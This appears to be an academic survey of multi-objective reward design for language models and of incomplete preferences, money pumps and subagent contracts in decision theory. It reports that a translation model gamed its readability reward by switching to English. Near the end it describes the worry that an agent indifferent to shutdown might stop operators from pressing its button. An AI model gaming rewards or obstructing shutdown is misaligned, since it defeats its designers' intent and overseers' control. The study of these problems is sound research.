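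They instead calculate the advantage for each reward separately and then add the results. The second response now has an advantage of 0.71 if it earns one point and 1.41 if it earns both. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves more generally that adding rewards first discards information about the trade-offs between them.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, and theirs did better on all three. On AIME, a mathematics competition, its accuracy was up to 6.3% higher for one model and 2.3% higher for another, and more of its answers stayed within the length limit.

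They also found that weights do not always produce the priorities a designer intends. If one objective is much easier than another, a model may concentrate on the easy one even when its weight is low. Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. For example, a model could earn the reward for a short answer only if the answer is correct. This rule is nonlinear, but it still produces an ordinary scalar reward.

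*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, in which the reward that varies most dominates training. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. If GRPO adds them before normalising, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. If it normalises each reward separately before adding them, both correlations are 0.71.

In one experiment, models were trained to translate English into Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It did this by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and it eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all. In one example it answered in simple English and scored 0.99 for readability.

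The researchers then asked another language model, whose judgments were not used in training, to compare the translations with those of the original, untrained model on both accuracy and readability. It preferred the GRPO model's translations 35.6% of the time and the MO-GRPO model's 68.8% of the time. MO-GRPO also did better with the two other models tested on Japanese and with both models tested on Chinese.

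These two methods support multi-objective agents less than they may seem to. Both still reduce the scores for each response to a single number before they change the model, but they normalise the scores before adding them. MO-GRPO in effect chooses new linear weights for each group of responses, so a designer who guessed good weights might get much of the benefit from ordinary GRPO. Giving every reward equal influence is also a trade-off that a designer would not always want.

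In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate preference model, which predicts the better of two responses, for each of 12 principles such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy. He then combined their scores into a reward for training a language model. Human judges preferred this language model by a large margin to one trained with a single preference model.

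Williams also compared several ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and a product, and found no differences distinguishable from noise. His results support dividing a judgement into simpler parts, but not choosing a nonlinear rule over a weighted sum. He notes that a weighted sum has no theoretical advantage over a single reward, but that its parts can be easier to specify. His models had at most 7 billion parameters, as did those named in the GDPO and MO-GRPO experiments, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

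### Whether separate objectives prevent specification errors

A specification error is a difference between what a reward measures and what its designer wants. Vamplew and colleagues expect fewer of these errors in multi-objective agents. They think defining several rewards and a utility function is more intuitive than designing one complicated reward. A designer could also use several independently written rewards, so that a mistake in one has less effect.

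*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models. If a reward model scores attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity separately, it is harder for a poor response to earn a high score, because it has to do well on all of them. The paper proposes using such a model alongside a strong single-score model.

The translation experiment comes closest to testing this. Readability was a flawed measure because English text could score highly on it, and normalising the rewards separately stopped the models from exploiting the flaw. But both methods used the same two measures, so MO-GRPO limited the damage by giving the accuracy score enough influence, without correcting the specification. The grid-world results have a similar explanation, since the linear agent also did well on the hidden measure once safety had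 enough weight.

Separate scores can also help a designer notice an error. When Williams fitted weights to a set of human preferences, only the preference model for sycophancy had a negative weight, which suggested that people tended to prefer the more sycophantic responses. A designer could then set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting the data again. Williams found that doing so slightly reduced agreement with the data, as one would expect if the data were at fault. A single preference model trained on the same data could have learned the same bias without showing it as a separate number.

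A direct test would have some designers specify a task with one reward and others specify it with several, give both groups the same amount of time, and compare the resulting agents on a measure neither group had seen. None of these experiments did that, but they give reasonable evidence that separate objectives make agents easier to tune, and one example of how separate objectives can expose a mistake in the data. Separating objectives does not help when the designer forgets one. If nobody scores the delivery robot on whether it blocks wheelchair users, it will not learn to leave room for them on the pavement, whether speed and safety are summed or kept separate.

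## Incomplete preferences as a way to avoid a single exchange rate

The replies so far mostly accept that the delivery robot's owner can always say how much safety a point of speed is worth, even if her answer depends on the scores or changes over time. Some economists and philosophers think that, within a certain range, she may have no answer. If so, the single scalar objective that the relocation objection relies on may not exist.

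Her preferences would then violate completeness, the first of the expected utility axioms. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called this axiom perhaps the most questionable of them all. Aumann thought that completeness, like other axioms, describes real people inaccurately but, unlike them, is also hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

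### The small-improvement argument

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, describe Patricia, who is deciding whether to become an artist or a banker. As an artist she would have creative freedom and be her own boss. As a banker she would have financial security and travel regularly. Neither life seems better for her overall, but they don't seem exactly equally good either. If they were, adding $1,000 to the salary in one would make it the better life, and it doesn't seem to.

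The same argument applies to the robot. Suppose its owner has no preference between A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10), but prefers A+ = (11, 0), a slightly faster version of A, to A. (Scores can go above 10 in this example.) If she were indifferent between A and C, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to C. If she still has no preference between A+ and C, she was not indifferent between A and C, and her preferences are incomplete.

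Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show in *Small amendment arguments* that this is one of three similar arguments, and identify the conditions of rationality each requires. They add that the arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and may do so only if the preferences are complete. For example, if the robot's owner had complete preferences, her answers would make her indifferent between A and C, and between C and A+, while she preferred A+ to A, which would violate transitivity.

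An owner might give the same answers because she has an exchange rate but hasn't worked it out yet. The argument is more convincing when further thought does not reveal one. Tarsney and colleagues therefore ask us to set aside Patricia's uncertainty and imagine in full detail how each life would go.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some options of this kind can still be compared. She adds a fourth relation, parity, to better, worse and equal. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) describes parity as something like rough equality and incomparability as the absence of any comparative relation, but treats the two alike in its decision theory. Parity is not transitive, as Doody notes in *Hard Choices Made Harder*. C could be on a par with both A and A+, even though A+ is better than A. The difference between parity and incomparability matters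 little to the relocation objection, since neither supplies an exchange rate. It does matter to Chang's proposal that AI systems should recognise cases of parity and leave them to people.

### A range of weights

The robot can have incomplete preferences if its owner allows every weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6. It then ranks one option at least as high as another only if that ranking holds for every allowed weight. We again assume that the scores are utilities.

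| Option | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A+ = (11, 0) | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| B = (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C = (0, 10) | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A and C are incomparable because A scores higher at a weight of 0.6 and C scores higher at 0.4. A+ is better than A at every weight, but at 0.4 it still scores only 4.4 to C's 6. The owner would have to raise A's speed score to 15 for A to score at least as high as C at every allowed weight.

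The robot can still settle many trade-offs. It will give up as much as two thirds of a point of safety for one more point of speed, but it won't give up one and a half points or more. Between these limits, it has no exchange rate.

The range of weights is an example of a multi-utility representation, a set of utility functions such that an agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) states the underlying theorem and credits it to Shapley and Baucells (1998) and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004). With finitely many outcomes, preferences have such a representation if and only if they are reflexive and transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. A single function is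 enough exactly when the preferences are also complete.

Aumann's earlier approach used only one function. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that this function agrees with every preference and indifference the agent has, but also ranks options that the agent leaves unranked. For the robot, a weight of 0.5 correctly puts A+ above A, and A above B, but it also puts A+ above C, which the robot leaves unranked. An objector could use that weight to find an acceptable choice from any menu, but not to tell which options the robot cannot compare.

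### Harsanyi's theorem without completeness

Harsanyi's theorem yields one weighted sum because it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. Danan and colleagues drop this assumption and keep the others. They prove that every utility function in the agent's set must then be a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities, plus a constant, with no negative weights. (The proof needs a technical condition, which holds for the robot.)

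When each objective has a complete ranking, as speed and safety do, the agent has a convex set of weightings, such as every weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6. Harsanyi's original case is the one where the set contains a single weighting. If the set contains every nonnegative weighting, the agent ranks two lotteries only when one is at least as good as the other on both objectives.

So anyone who uses Harsanyi's theorem to derive a single exchange rate has to defend completeness as well as ex ante Pareto. But the theorem still excludes an owner who values each delivery by its lower score, because every function in the set is a weighted sum.

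The objectives may also be incomplete. Suppose the owner has two measures of safety, one based on injuries and one based on near misses, and cannot say which is right. The robot might weight speed against safety at 3 to 1 under the first measure and 1 to 3 under the second. Danan and colleagues use an example with these weights to show that the weights cannot always be separated from the utilities. A robot that allowed either set of weights with either measure would have different preferences from one that kept each set with its own measure.

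Their theorem also allows a group to be more decisive than its members. Suppose Alice and Bob own the robot together, and both allow every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. A robot that uses only 0.5 respects every ranking they share, but it treats A and C as equally good, which neither owner does.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, rule this out with a principle from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. Under this principle, a group may rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. They assume that all the members' utility functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way. They then prove that whichever utility function is taken from each member, the group's set of utility functions must contain a weighted sum of those chosen. If the group also satisfies the ordinary Pareto condition, it must adopt any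 set that all its members share, so Alice and Bob's robot has to keep the whole range.

This result arises because each person is undecided about the weight. If Alice had a fixed weight of 0.4 and Bob a fixed weight of 0.6, a robot with a single weight of 0.5 would satisfy both principles.

Kurata and Nakamura's principle is harder to defend when people are unsure about facts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* describes two politicians who compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to each of them. The reform gives 30 to one of them and −70 to the other, depending on future events. Both think the probability of either result could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If a politician's chance of gaining is 0.8, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to that politician. So neither politician ranks the status quo at least as high as the reform, and the principle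 forbids society to rank it that high. Yet the reform is certain to give them a total utility of −40.

To address this, the paper applies the principle only where people's tastes do not conflict. For every combination of the members' probability distributions, society's set must then contain a weighted average of them.

### What one choice can reveal

An agent with incomplete preferences can still choose by selecting any maximal option, meaning an option such that it prefers nothing else on the menu. Evren identifies a class of preferences for which an observer can find all the maximal options by scalarising, provided the menu is convex (it includes every mixture of its options). For these preferences, an option on such a menu is maximal if and only if some utility function in the agent's set gives it the highest expected utility.

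Suppose the robot's menu contains A, C and every mixture of them. A weight of 0.6 selects A, a weight of 0.4 selects C, and at 0.5 every option ties. The observer can go through the weights one at a time and collect the results.

This method requires every function in the set to score one option strictly higher than another whenever the agent strictly prefers it. The robot's weights don't quite meet this requirement. The robot prefers A to B because A scores at least as high at every weight and higher at most of them, but the two tie at 0.4, one of the two end weights, so maximising with that weight could select B. If the end weights were left out, an option on a curved Pareto front that is best only at 0.4 would still be maximal, but no remaining weight would select it. Evren avoids both problems by counting a strict preference only when every function gives the preferred lottery a strictly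 higher expected utility. The robot would then leave A and B unranked.

The menu also has to be convex. Suppose the owner widens the range of weights to between 0.3 and 0.7, and the robot must again pick one policy and keep to it. A and C now each score from 3 to 7, depending on the weight, while B always scores 4, so B is incomparable with both. The robot may select B even though no weight gives it the highest score. This is some help to an owner who wants B, but the robot's preferences don't guarantee that it will choose B.

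A series of choices may fit no single weight even when each choice fits some weight. With the earlier range of 0.4 to 0.6, the robot is permitted to choose A from {A, C} on Monday and C from {A+, C} on Tuesday. The first choice fits only weights of at least 0.5, and the second fits only weights up to 10/21 (about 0.476), so no weight fits both.

A nonlinear function would not help either. To fit these choices, it would have to rank A at least as high as C and C at least as high as A+, so it could not rank A+ above A. Therefore, no scalar function that depends only on the scores and increases with speed can describe this robot's behaviour.

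One objection is that something still made the robot choose A on Monday. Evren mentions models in which an agent first finds the maximal options and then applies a second criterion. If the robot's second criterion is always a weight of 0.5, with a fixed rule for ties, it behaves like an agent with complete preferences. If it instead tosses a coin or repeats its last choice, the owner has settled how the robot will act without settling how much safety is worth. This may leave the robot with a worse option after several choices, since it could exchange A+ for C and then C for A.

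### Gambles with incomparable prizes

Incomplete preferences also cause difficulties in a single choice when the options are gambles. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) poses the best-known puzzle. In the robot example, C+ is (0, 11), a slightly safer version of C, and a fair coin decides the result of each gamble.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | C |
| Sweetened | C+ | A+ |

The robot does not prefer C+ to A on heads, or A+ to C on tails, so it can be certain that the sweetened gamble will not lead to a result it prefers. But the sweetened gamble offers equal chances of A+ and C+, while the plain one offers equal chances of A and C. Its average scores are (5.5, 5.5), compared with (5, 5) for the plain gamble, so it scores higher whatever the weights.

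Hare says the agent should take the sweetened gamble, while Bales and colleagues think it may choose either. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits an action if its result will be no worse than the alternative's however things turn out. This conflicts with prospectism, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under some way of completing the agent's preferences.

One argument for permitting the plain gamble is that the robot may defer to what it would prefer if it knew how the coin would land. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that deferring in this way does not work in general. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. Whichever way the coin landed, a robot that knew the result would prefer the gamble that gave A+, but before the toss it should be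 indifferent between the two.

They also argue directly for the sweetened gamble. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if it doesn't care which comes with heads and which with tails. Nobody disputes this indifference when one prize is at least as good as the other in every way. If a coin flip decides whether a person gets an apple or poison, the person should not care which comes with heads, and the same holds for poison and an orange. Transitivity and a principle close to independence then imply that the person should also be coin-flip indifferent between an apple and an orange, even if they cannot compare the two. The robot should therefore not care if A and C are swapped in the plain gamble, and after the swap, the sweetened gamble is better than the plain one whichever way the coin lands.

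*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (Bader, 2017) also defends judging gambles by their chances of better results when some results are incomparable. This seems right for the robot, because the sweetened gamble raises its average speed and safety, the only things its owner has asked for.

### Preferring a gamble to every one of its prizes

Lederman considers a weaker principle, negative dominance, under which an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The robot can prefer the sweetened gamble without violating this principle, because it prefers A+ to A.

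However, the robot violates negative dominance in a more familiar case. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, it prefers neither A nor C to B. But it prefers a coin flip between A and C, which has an expected score of 5 at every weight, to B, which scores 4. The owner will receive either A or C, never their average of (5, 5).

Lederman proves that negative dominance and independence conflict for agents much like this one. In one of his models, one option is better than another when it lies above two lines of different slopes drawn through the other. This is equivalent to allowing a range of weights. With slopes of −2 and −1/2, the weights run from 1/3 to 2/3. The proof assumes that when options differ on only one dimension, the agent values a gamble among them at its average.

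An agent could keep negative dominance and give up independence. Lederman shows that this is consistent, using a model in which the agent leaves every trade-off between dimensions unranked. The agent values a gamble at its average only if all the possible prizes are comparable with each other. Such a robot would not value the coin flip between A and C at (5, 5), and would have no preference between the flip and B. Lederman has not found a simple utility function, or set of utility functions, that represents such preferences.

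Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance instead. They imagine a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation, and a mystery package with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation linearly would prefer the $160,000 job, even if they could not compare it with either possible package. They suggest that negative dominance puts too much weight on overall rankings of outcomes and too little on the reasons behind those rankings.

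### The conflict in *Share the Sugar*

Tarsney and colleagues show that the difficulty also arises when the objectives belong to different people. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a delivery robot, and neither owner can compare A with C or A+ with C.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice gets A, Bob gets C | Alice gets C, Bob gets A |
| 2 | Both get A+ | Both get C |

If we compare either outcome of the first lottery with both people getting C, only one person's result differs. That person cannot compare the two results, so it is hard to see how one outcome could be better overall than the other. The same is true of the comparison with both getting A, and a small enough improvement from A to A+ should not change this. Every outcome of the second lottery is then incomparable with every outcome of the first, so negative dominance implies that the second lottery is not better.

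Two lotteries affect Alice and Bob. In the first, each has a half chance of A and a half chance of C. In the second, each has a half chance of the better outcome A+ and a half chance of C. Tarsney and colleagues use a weak form of ex ante Pareto, on which a lottery is better overall if it gives some people clearly better chances and everyone else equally good ones. This makes the second lottery better. Anyone who accepts their background assumptions has to give up incomparability, negative dominance or this form of ex ante Pareto.

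Spears takes the result as an argument against incomparability, Lederman rejects negative dominance, and Tarsney rejects the Pareto principle. Egalitarians have a separate reason to reject that principle, because it rules out caring about how equal people's lives turn out to be. Another reason to reject it is that people gain nothing from how their lives might have gone. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that neither reason is obviously connected to incomparability.

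They also offer a weaker principle to soften the loss of negative dominance. It allows one lottery to be better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ between completions. They conjecture that the principle is compatible with their other assumptions when the number of outcomes is finite.

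The robot with a range of weights always satisfies the weaker principle, because at any single weight, one lottery can have a higher average than another only if at least one of its prizes scores higher than one of the other's. When the coin flip is compared with B, that prize is A at high weights and C at low ones. The robot therefore violates negative dominance in its original form but satisfies both independence and ex ante Pareto. This loss seems tolerable, since the owner can always explain why the robot prefers the coin flip.

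Someone who rejects all incomparability also has to explain why principles about lotteries should settle whether Patricia's life as an artist is comparable with her life as a banker. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that this order of explanation seems backwards, because a lottery's value presumably depends on the value of its outcomes.

### Uncertain objectives for AI systems

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2018) argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He bases this on proofs in population ethics that no ranking of populations satisfies all of a set of principles that most people find hard to reject.

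Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox is a well-known example. Population X has a million people with excellent lives. Population Y has the same people and many others whose lives are barely worth living. Population Z is the same size as Y, but everyone in it has an equally modest life, and its total well-being is higher. Many people judge that Y is no worse than X, that Z is better than Y, and that X is better than Z. No complete and transitive ranking is consistent with all three judgements, so an AI with a fixed utility function over populations must reject at least one of them outright.

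Eckersley considers two alternatives, in which the AI has either a partial ordering, which might leave X and Z unranked, or probabilities over several complete rankings. He shows that the impossibility results then become "uncertainty theorems", which set a minimum on how uncertain the AI must be. In Parfit's case, every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. The AI must therefore give at least one of the judgements a probability of 1/3 or more of being wrong. He also conjectures that uncertainty about objectives is connected to avoiding severe unintended consequences.

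A partial ordering has no single exchange rate, but assigning probabilities to different exchange rates can bring one back if the AI averages over them. If the robot's owner gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6 a probability of one half each, and the robot maximises its expected score, it will behave exactly like a robot with a fixed weight of 0.5. To avoid this, the robot needs a rule that doesn't average, such as leaving its current policy only when every allowed weight favours the change.

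## Whether repeated choice forces incomplete preferences to become complete

An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of acceptable exchanges and end up worse off. The delivery robot, whose weights on speed range from 0.4 to 0.6, has no preference between A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10), so it may trade A for C. It may then trade C for A− = (9, 0), which is worse than the A it started with.

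| Option | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 4 | 6 |
| C = (0, 10) | 6 | 4 |
| A− = (9, 0) | 3.6 | 5.4 |

C and A− are also incomparable, so the robot may accept again. It now has A−, which is worse than A at every weight.

Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. A robot with complete and transitive preferences can't be led through this one. If it will trade A for C, it ranks C at least as high as A, and therefore higher than A−, so it refuses the second trade. Some people conclude that a capable agent would complete its preferences to protect itself. If so, the relocation objection would eventually be right about such agents, even if it is wrong about them at first.

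### A committee whose members can each veto

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, takes "no preference" to mean that the agent keeps whatever it already has. He models the agent as a committee in which each member has a utility function. The committee accepts an exchange only if no member loses by it. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will exchange a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both, but it will never exchange pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse.

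Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The robot's committee needs two members, one with a weight of 0.4 on speed and the other 0.6, because any weight between these gives a score between theirs. Exchanging A for C would lower the second member's score from 6 to 4, so that member vetoes the exchange and the robot avoids the trap.

Financial markets were Wentworth's main example. A market's preferences depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on past trades. A market therefore has no utility function in general, although nobody can take money from it by leading it through a cycle of trades.

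But vetoes can also block improvements. If the robot has A and can reach A+ = (11, 0) only by first exchanging A for C, one member vetoes that exchange, even though both members would gain from the two exchanges together. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes two kinds of efficiency. A system is weakly efficient if no money pump works on it, and strongly efficient if it also takes every certain gain. The committee is only weakly efficient.

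### The contract between John and David

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded Wentworth that the members would take such gains. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains the argument with an example in which Wentworth and Lorell have to share a pizza.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
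| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David get three chances to exchange their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto an exchange. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on moves from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they then have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

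Whether both gain from the contract depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that, in 100 evenings, they have mushroom and are offered anchovy on 10, and have anchovy and are offered pepperoni on 30 others. John loses 10 and gains 60, so the contract would leave him 50 better off. David gains 2 on each of the 10 evenings and loses 1 on each of the 30, so he would refuse to sign because the contract would leave him 10 worse off.

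Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. When they sign, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and 10 mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni. John and David each gain 10.

The general argument concerns what Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness, where an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them, as with A+, A and C. They argue that a random contract can always improve on such preferences by moving some probability from a worse option to a better one. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them. An agent that keeps signing improving contracts would therefore stop only when it has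 a utility function.

Even if this is correct, it is not enough to support the relocation objection. The contract produces a ranking of outcomes, but an exchange rate that also applies to lotteries requires the other expected utility axioms. When a commenter asked about one of these, independence, Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into it much. The members also still have to bargain over which complete ranking to adopt.

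### What the contract assumes

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. John and David ignore future offers when they trade but think about them carefully when they sign the contract. This would make sense if a designer, evolution or a training process had shaped the preferences beforehand. If John and David also looked ahead while trading, the value of each pizza would depend on the time left and on what they had learned about future offers, so the contract might have to specify a policy rather than a fixed ranking. They also need to agree on how likely each offer is. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they might be able to add bets or insurance to the contract.

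In the comments, they add that the argument does not cover trades that have no chance of happening. Another commenter gives the example of death, which is irreversible. A contract cannot help John and David by moving them through an outcome in which one of them is dead.

Another comment on *Why Not Subagents?* points out that a random contract can still miss gains. If the pair have mushroom and are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they make both trades only when David has given up his veto, which happens a third of the time in the example above. Wentworth replied that a better contract may exist, but that he needed only to show that some contract improves on strongly incomplete preferences.

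The drawbacks of contracts may also outweigh their benefits. One commenter cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, an economic result showing that traders who each know only their own valuations cannot always make every trade that would benefit them both. David, for example, has a reason to exaggerate his love of anchovies so that he gives up his veto less often. A contract that made each side disclose private information under set conditions might help, but the commenter expects it to take a lot of resources.

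This objection is strong when the members are people or companies. It is weaker for a robot's speed and safety modules, because the designer can read both estimates and does not need to let the modules bargain.

### Thornley's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he identifies one such assumption. *Why Not Subagents?* assumes that an agent with incomplete preferences follows a short-sighted veto rule, but Thornley thinks the agent could do better with another rule, which he calls Caprice.

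Under Caprice, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence gives a result at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It may choose any of the remaining sequences. A robot that foresees the trap considers three possible results, A, C and A−, and rejects A− because A is better at every weight. If the second offer is A+ instead, it rejects A because it can reach A+ through C. It may then finish with C or A+. The contract would add nothing, since the robot already avoids every result it ranks below another.

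Thornley then argues that if the agent knows what trades are coming, it can follow Caprice. If it doesn't, it may miss A+, but it will not notice the loss and so has no reason to change its preferences. Only someone who can foresee more than the agent, such as its designer, could have a reason to complete them.

Even a designer who looks ahead can't always help a robot that doesn't. Suppose the robot must choose between A and C in one of two equally likely situations. In the first, choosing C would later give it a chance of A+. In the second, choosing A would later give it a chance of C+ = (0, 11). If the robot chooses A with probability *p*, the probability that it misses an improvement on the option it chose is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). This is 0.5 for every *p*, so making the robot always prefer A, or always prefer C, would not reduce it. If the first situation had a probability of 0.6, the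 designer could reduce the probability of a miss to 0.4 by making the robot always choose C.

Wentworth objected that a far-sighted agent may still not know which trades it will get. Thornley answered that such an agent can treat each choice as a lottery. Suppose that exchanging A for C gives the robot a 0.5 chance of being offered A+, which it would accept with a probability of 0.2. The exchange then has a 0.1 chance of ending in A+ and a 0.9 chance of ending in C, with average scores of (1.1, 9). This lottery scores higher than A at a weight of 0.4 (5.84 against 4) but lower at 0.6 (4.26 against 6), so the robot has no preference between them and keeping A is permissible.

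This seems right as a reply to the claim that every capable agent must complete its preferences, but it does not show that an agent would protect the gaps in them. Thornley accepts that turning a gap into a preference would not make the agent do anything it now considers worse, so the agent may not mind losing the gap. A designer who wants the gaps to last has to preserve them some other way.

### Petersen's rule

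In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formalized the idea of a better decision rule and proved a set of theorems about it. He started with Strong Maximality, a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent following this rule removes every option it ranks below another, then any option it considers exactly as good as one already removed. The rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

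Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans, which specify a choice for every situation the agent might reach. A plan is permissible if it meets two conditions:

- It passes Strong Maximality among the plans that are available now.
- No other plan that passes was more choiceworthy than it at an earlier point.

The second condition works as a tie-breaker, so the rule never makes the agent choose something it considers worse. It keeps the robot out of the trap:

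| What the robot has | Possible results | Meet the first condition | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the start | A, C, A− | A, C | A, C |
| C, with an offer of A− | C, A− | C, A− | C |

At the second step, the robot still cannot compare C with A−. But at the start C was permissible and A− was not, because A was better than A−. The robot therefore stays with C.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule neither accepts sure losses nor gives up sure gains, which is the strong kind of efficiency that the committee lacks. When the agent knows in advance every choice it will face, it can reach exactly those results that pass Strong Maximality at the start.

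He proves that the agent's judgements about choices under uncertainty stay consistent over time. A plan that is permissible now remains permissible later, and any continuation permissible later was also permissible earlier. If the agent chooses a favourite plan afresh at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent instead reasons backwards from its last possible choice, the proof does not need this condition. Both versions assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it has precise probabilities, so only its utilities can be indefinite.

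The philosopher Gustafsson, who defends the money-pump argument, rejects such rules. He argues that when the robot has C and is offered A−, it has no reason to care that it once had A. Nothing still available is better than A−, so the robot has no reason to rule it out. He relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

The principle is plausible as a claim about reasons, but a designer doesn't have to build it into a robot. Remembering A is easy, and the memory only settles a choice that the robot's preferences leave open. The same protection would be harder for an agent with cyclic preferences, because at some point it would have to follow its plan against its current preference.

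### How far new options complete the preferences

Even if the rule protects the robot, its past choices could gradually settle every comparison until it behaved as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it does not happen when the agent knows its possible choices from the start or can assign probabilities to them, because the agent chooses a whole plan and the rule never removes a plan that was permissible at the start.

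An agent that encounters choices it had not imagined is a harder case. If these lead only to results it had already considered, Petersen proves that it can still choose any of the permissible options. But new results can trammel it. If the robot chooses C over A without knowing that A− exists, and is later offered A−, the rule requires it to keep C, so it reliably chooses C over A− even though it cannot compare the two.

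Petersen shows a limit on how far repeated choice can complete an agent's preferences. The options are divided into *n* classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices the agent has made, its choice stays open among at least *n* options. For example, if an agent can compare only routes of the same colour, its choice between the best red route and the best blue one always stays open.

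This result does not cover the robot with a range of weights, because the robot's options do not divide in this way. It can compare A with B = (4, 4), and B with C, but not A with C. A separate theorem does apply if no new choice involves chance. By this theorem, the choice stays open among options that the agent cannot compare with one another, provided it ranks no option of any kind above them. Petersen leaves out cases that combine unimagined options with chance, and his conclusion about agents that know their choices in advance relies on a conceptual argument rather than a proof.

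### Whether picking a plan completes the preferences

Wentworth was not satisfied, and in his reply to Petersen he describes an agent that picks one of several permissible plans at the first moment and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In his view, trammelling still occurs, all of it at the start, even though nobody can predict which plan the agent will pick.

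Wentworth is mainly concerned with agents that people need to be able to shut down. An agent with no preference about whether someone presses its shutdown button might pick a plan in which the button stays unpressed. If it then carries out that plan by stopping its operators from pressing the button, the gap in its preferences has not helped them.

Petersen answers that picking a permissible plan is different from preferring it. He likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

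The difference matters when we predict other choices. Given A, A+ and C, the robot may choose A+ one day and C the next. A complete ranking could explain this only if it ranked A+ and C equally. The robot would then always choose C+ from A+, C and C+, but a robot with incomplete preferences may still choose A+.

Both of them are right about part of the robot's behaviour. Once the robot has picked a plan, a complete ranking can describe what it does in that run, but no fixed ranking describes what it does over many runs unless the designer has given it a fixed way to pick. Anyone who says that the robot has a single scalar objective therefore has to say whether that objective applies to one run or to the robot across all its runs.

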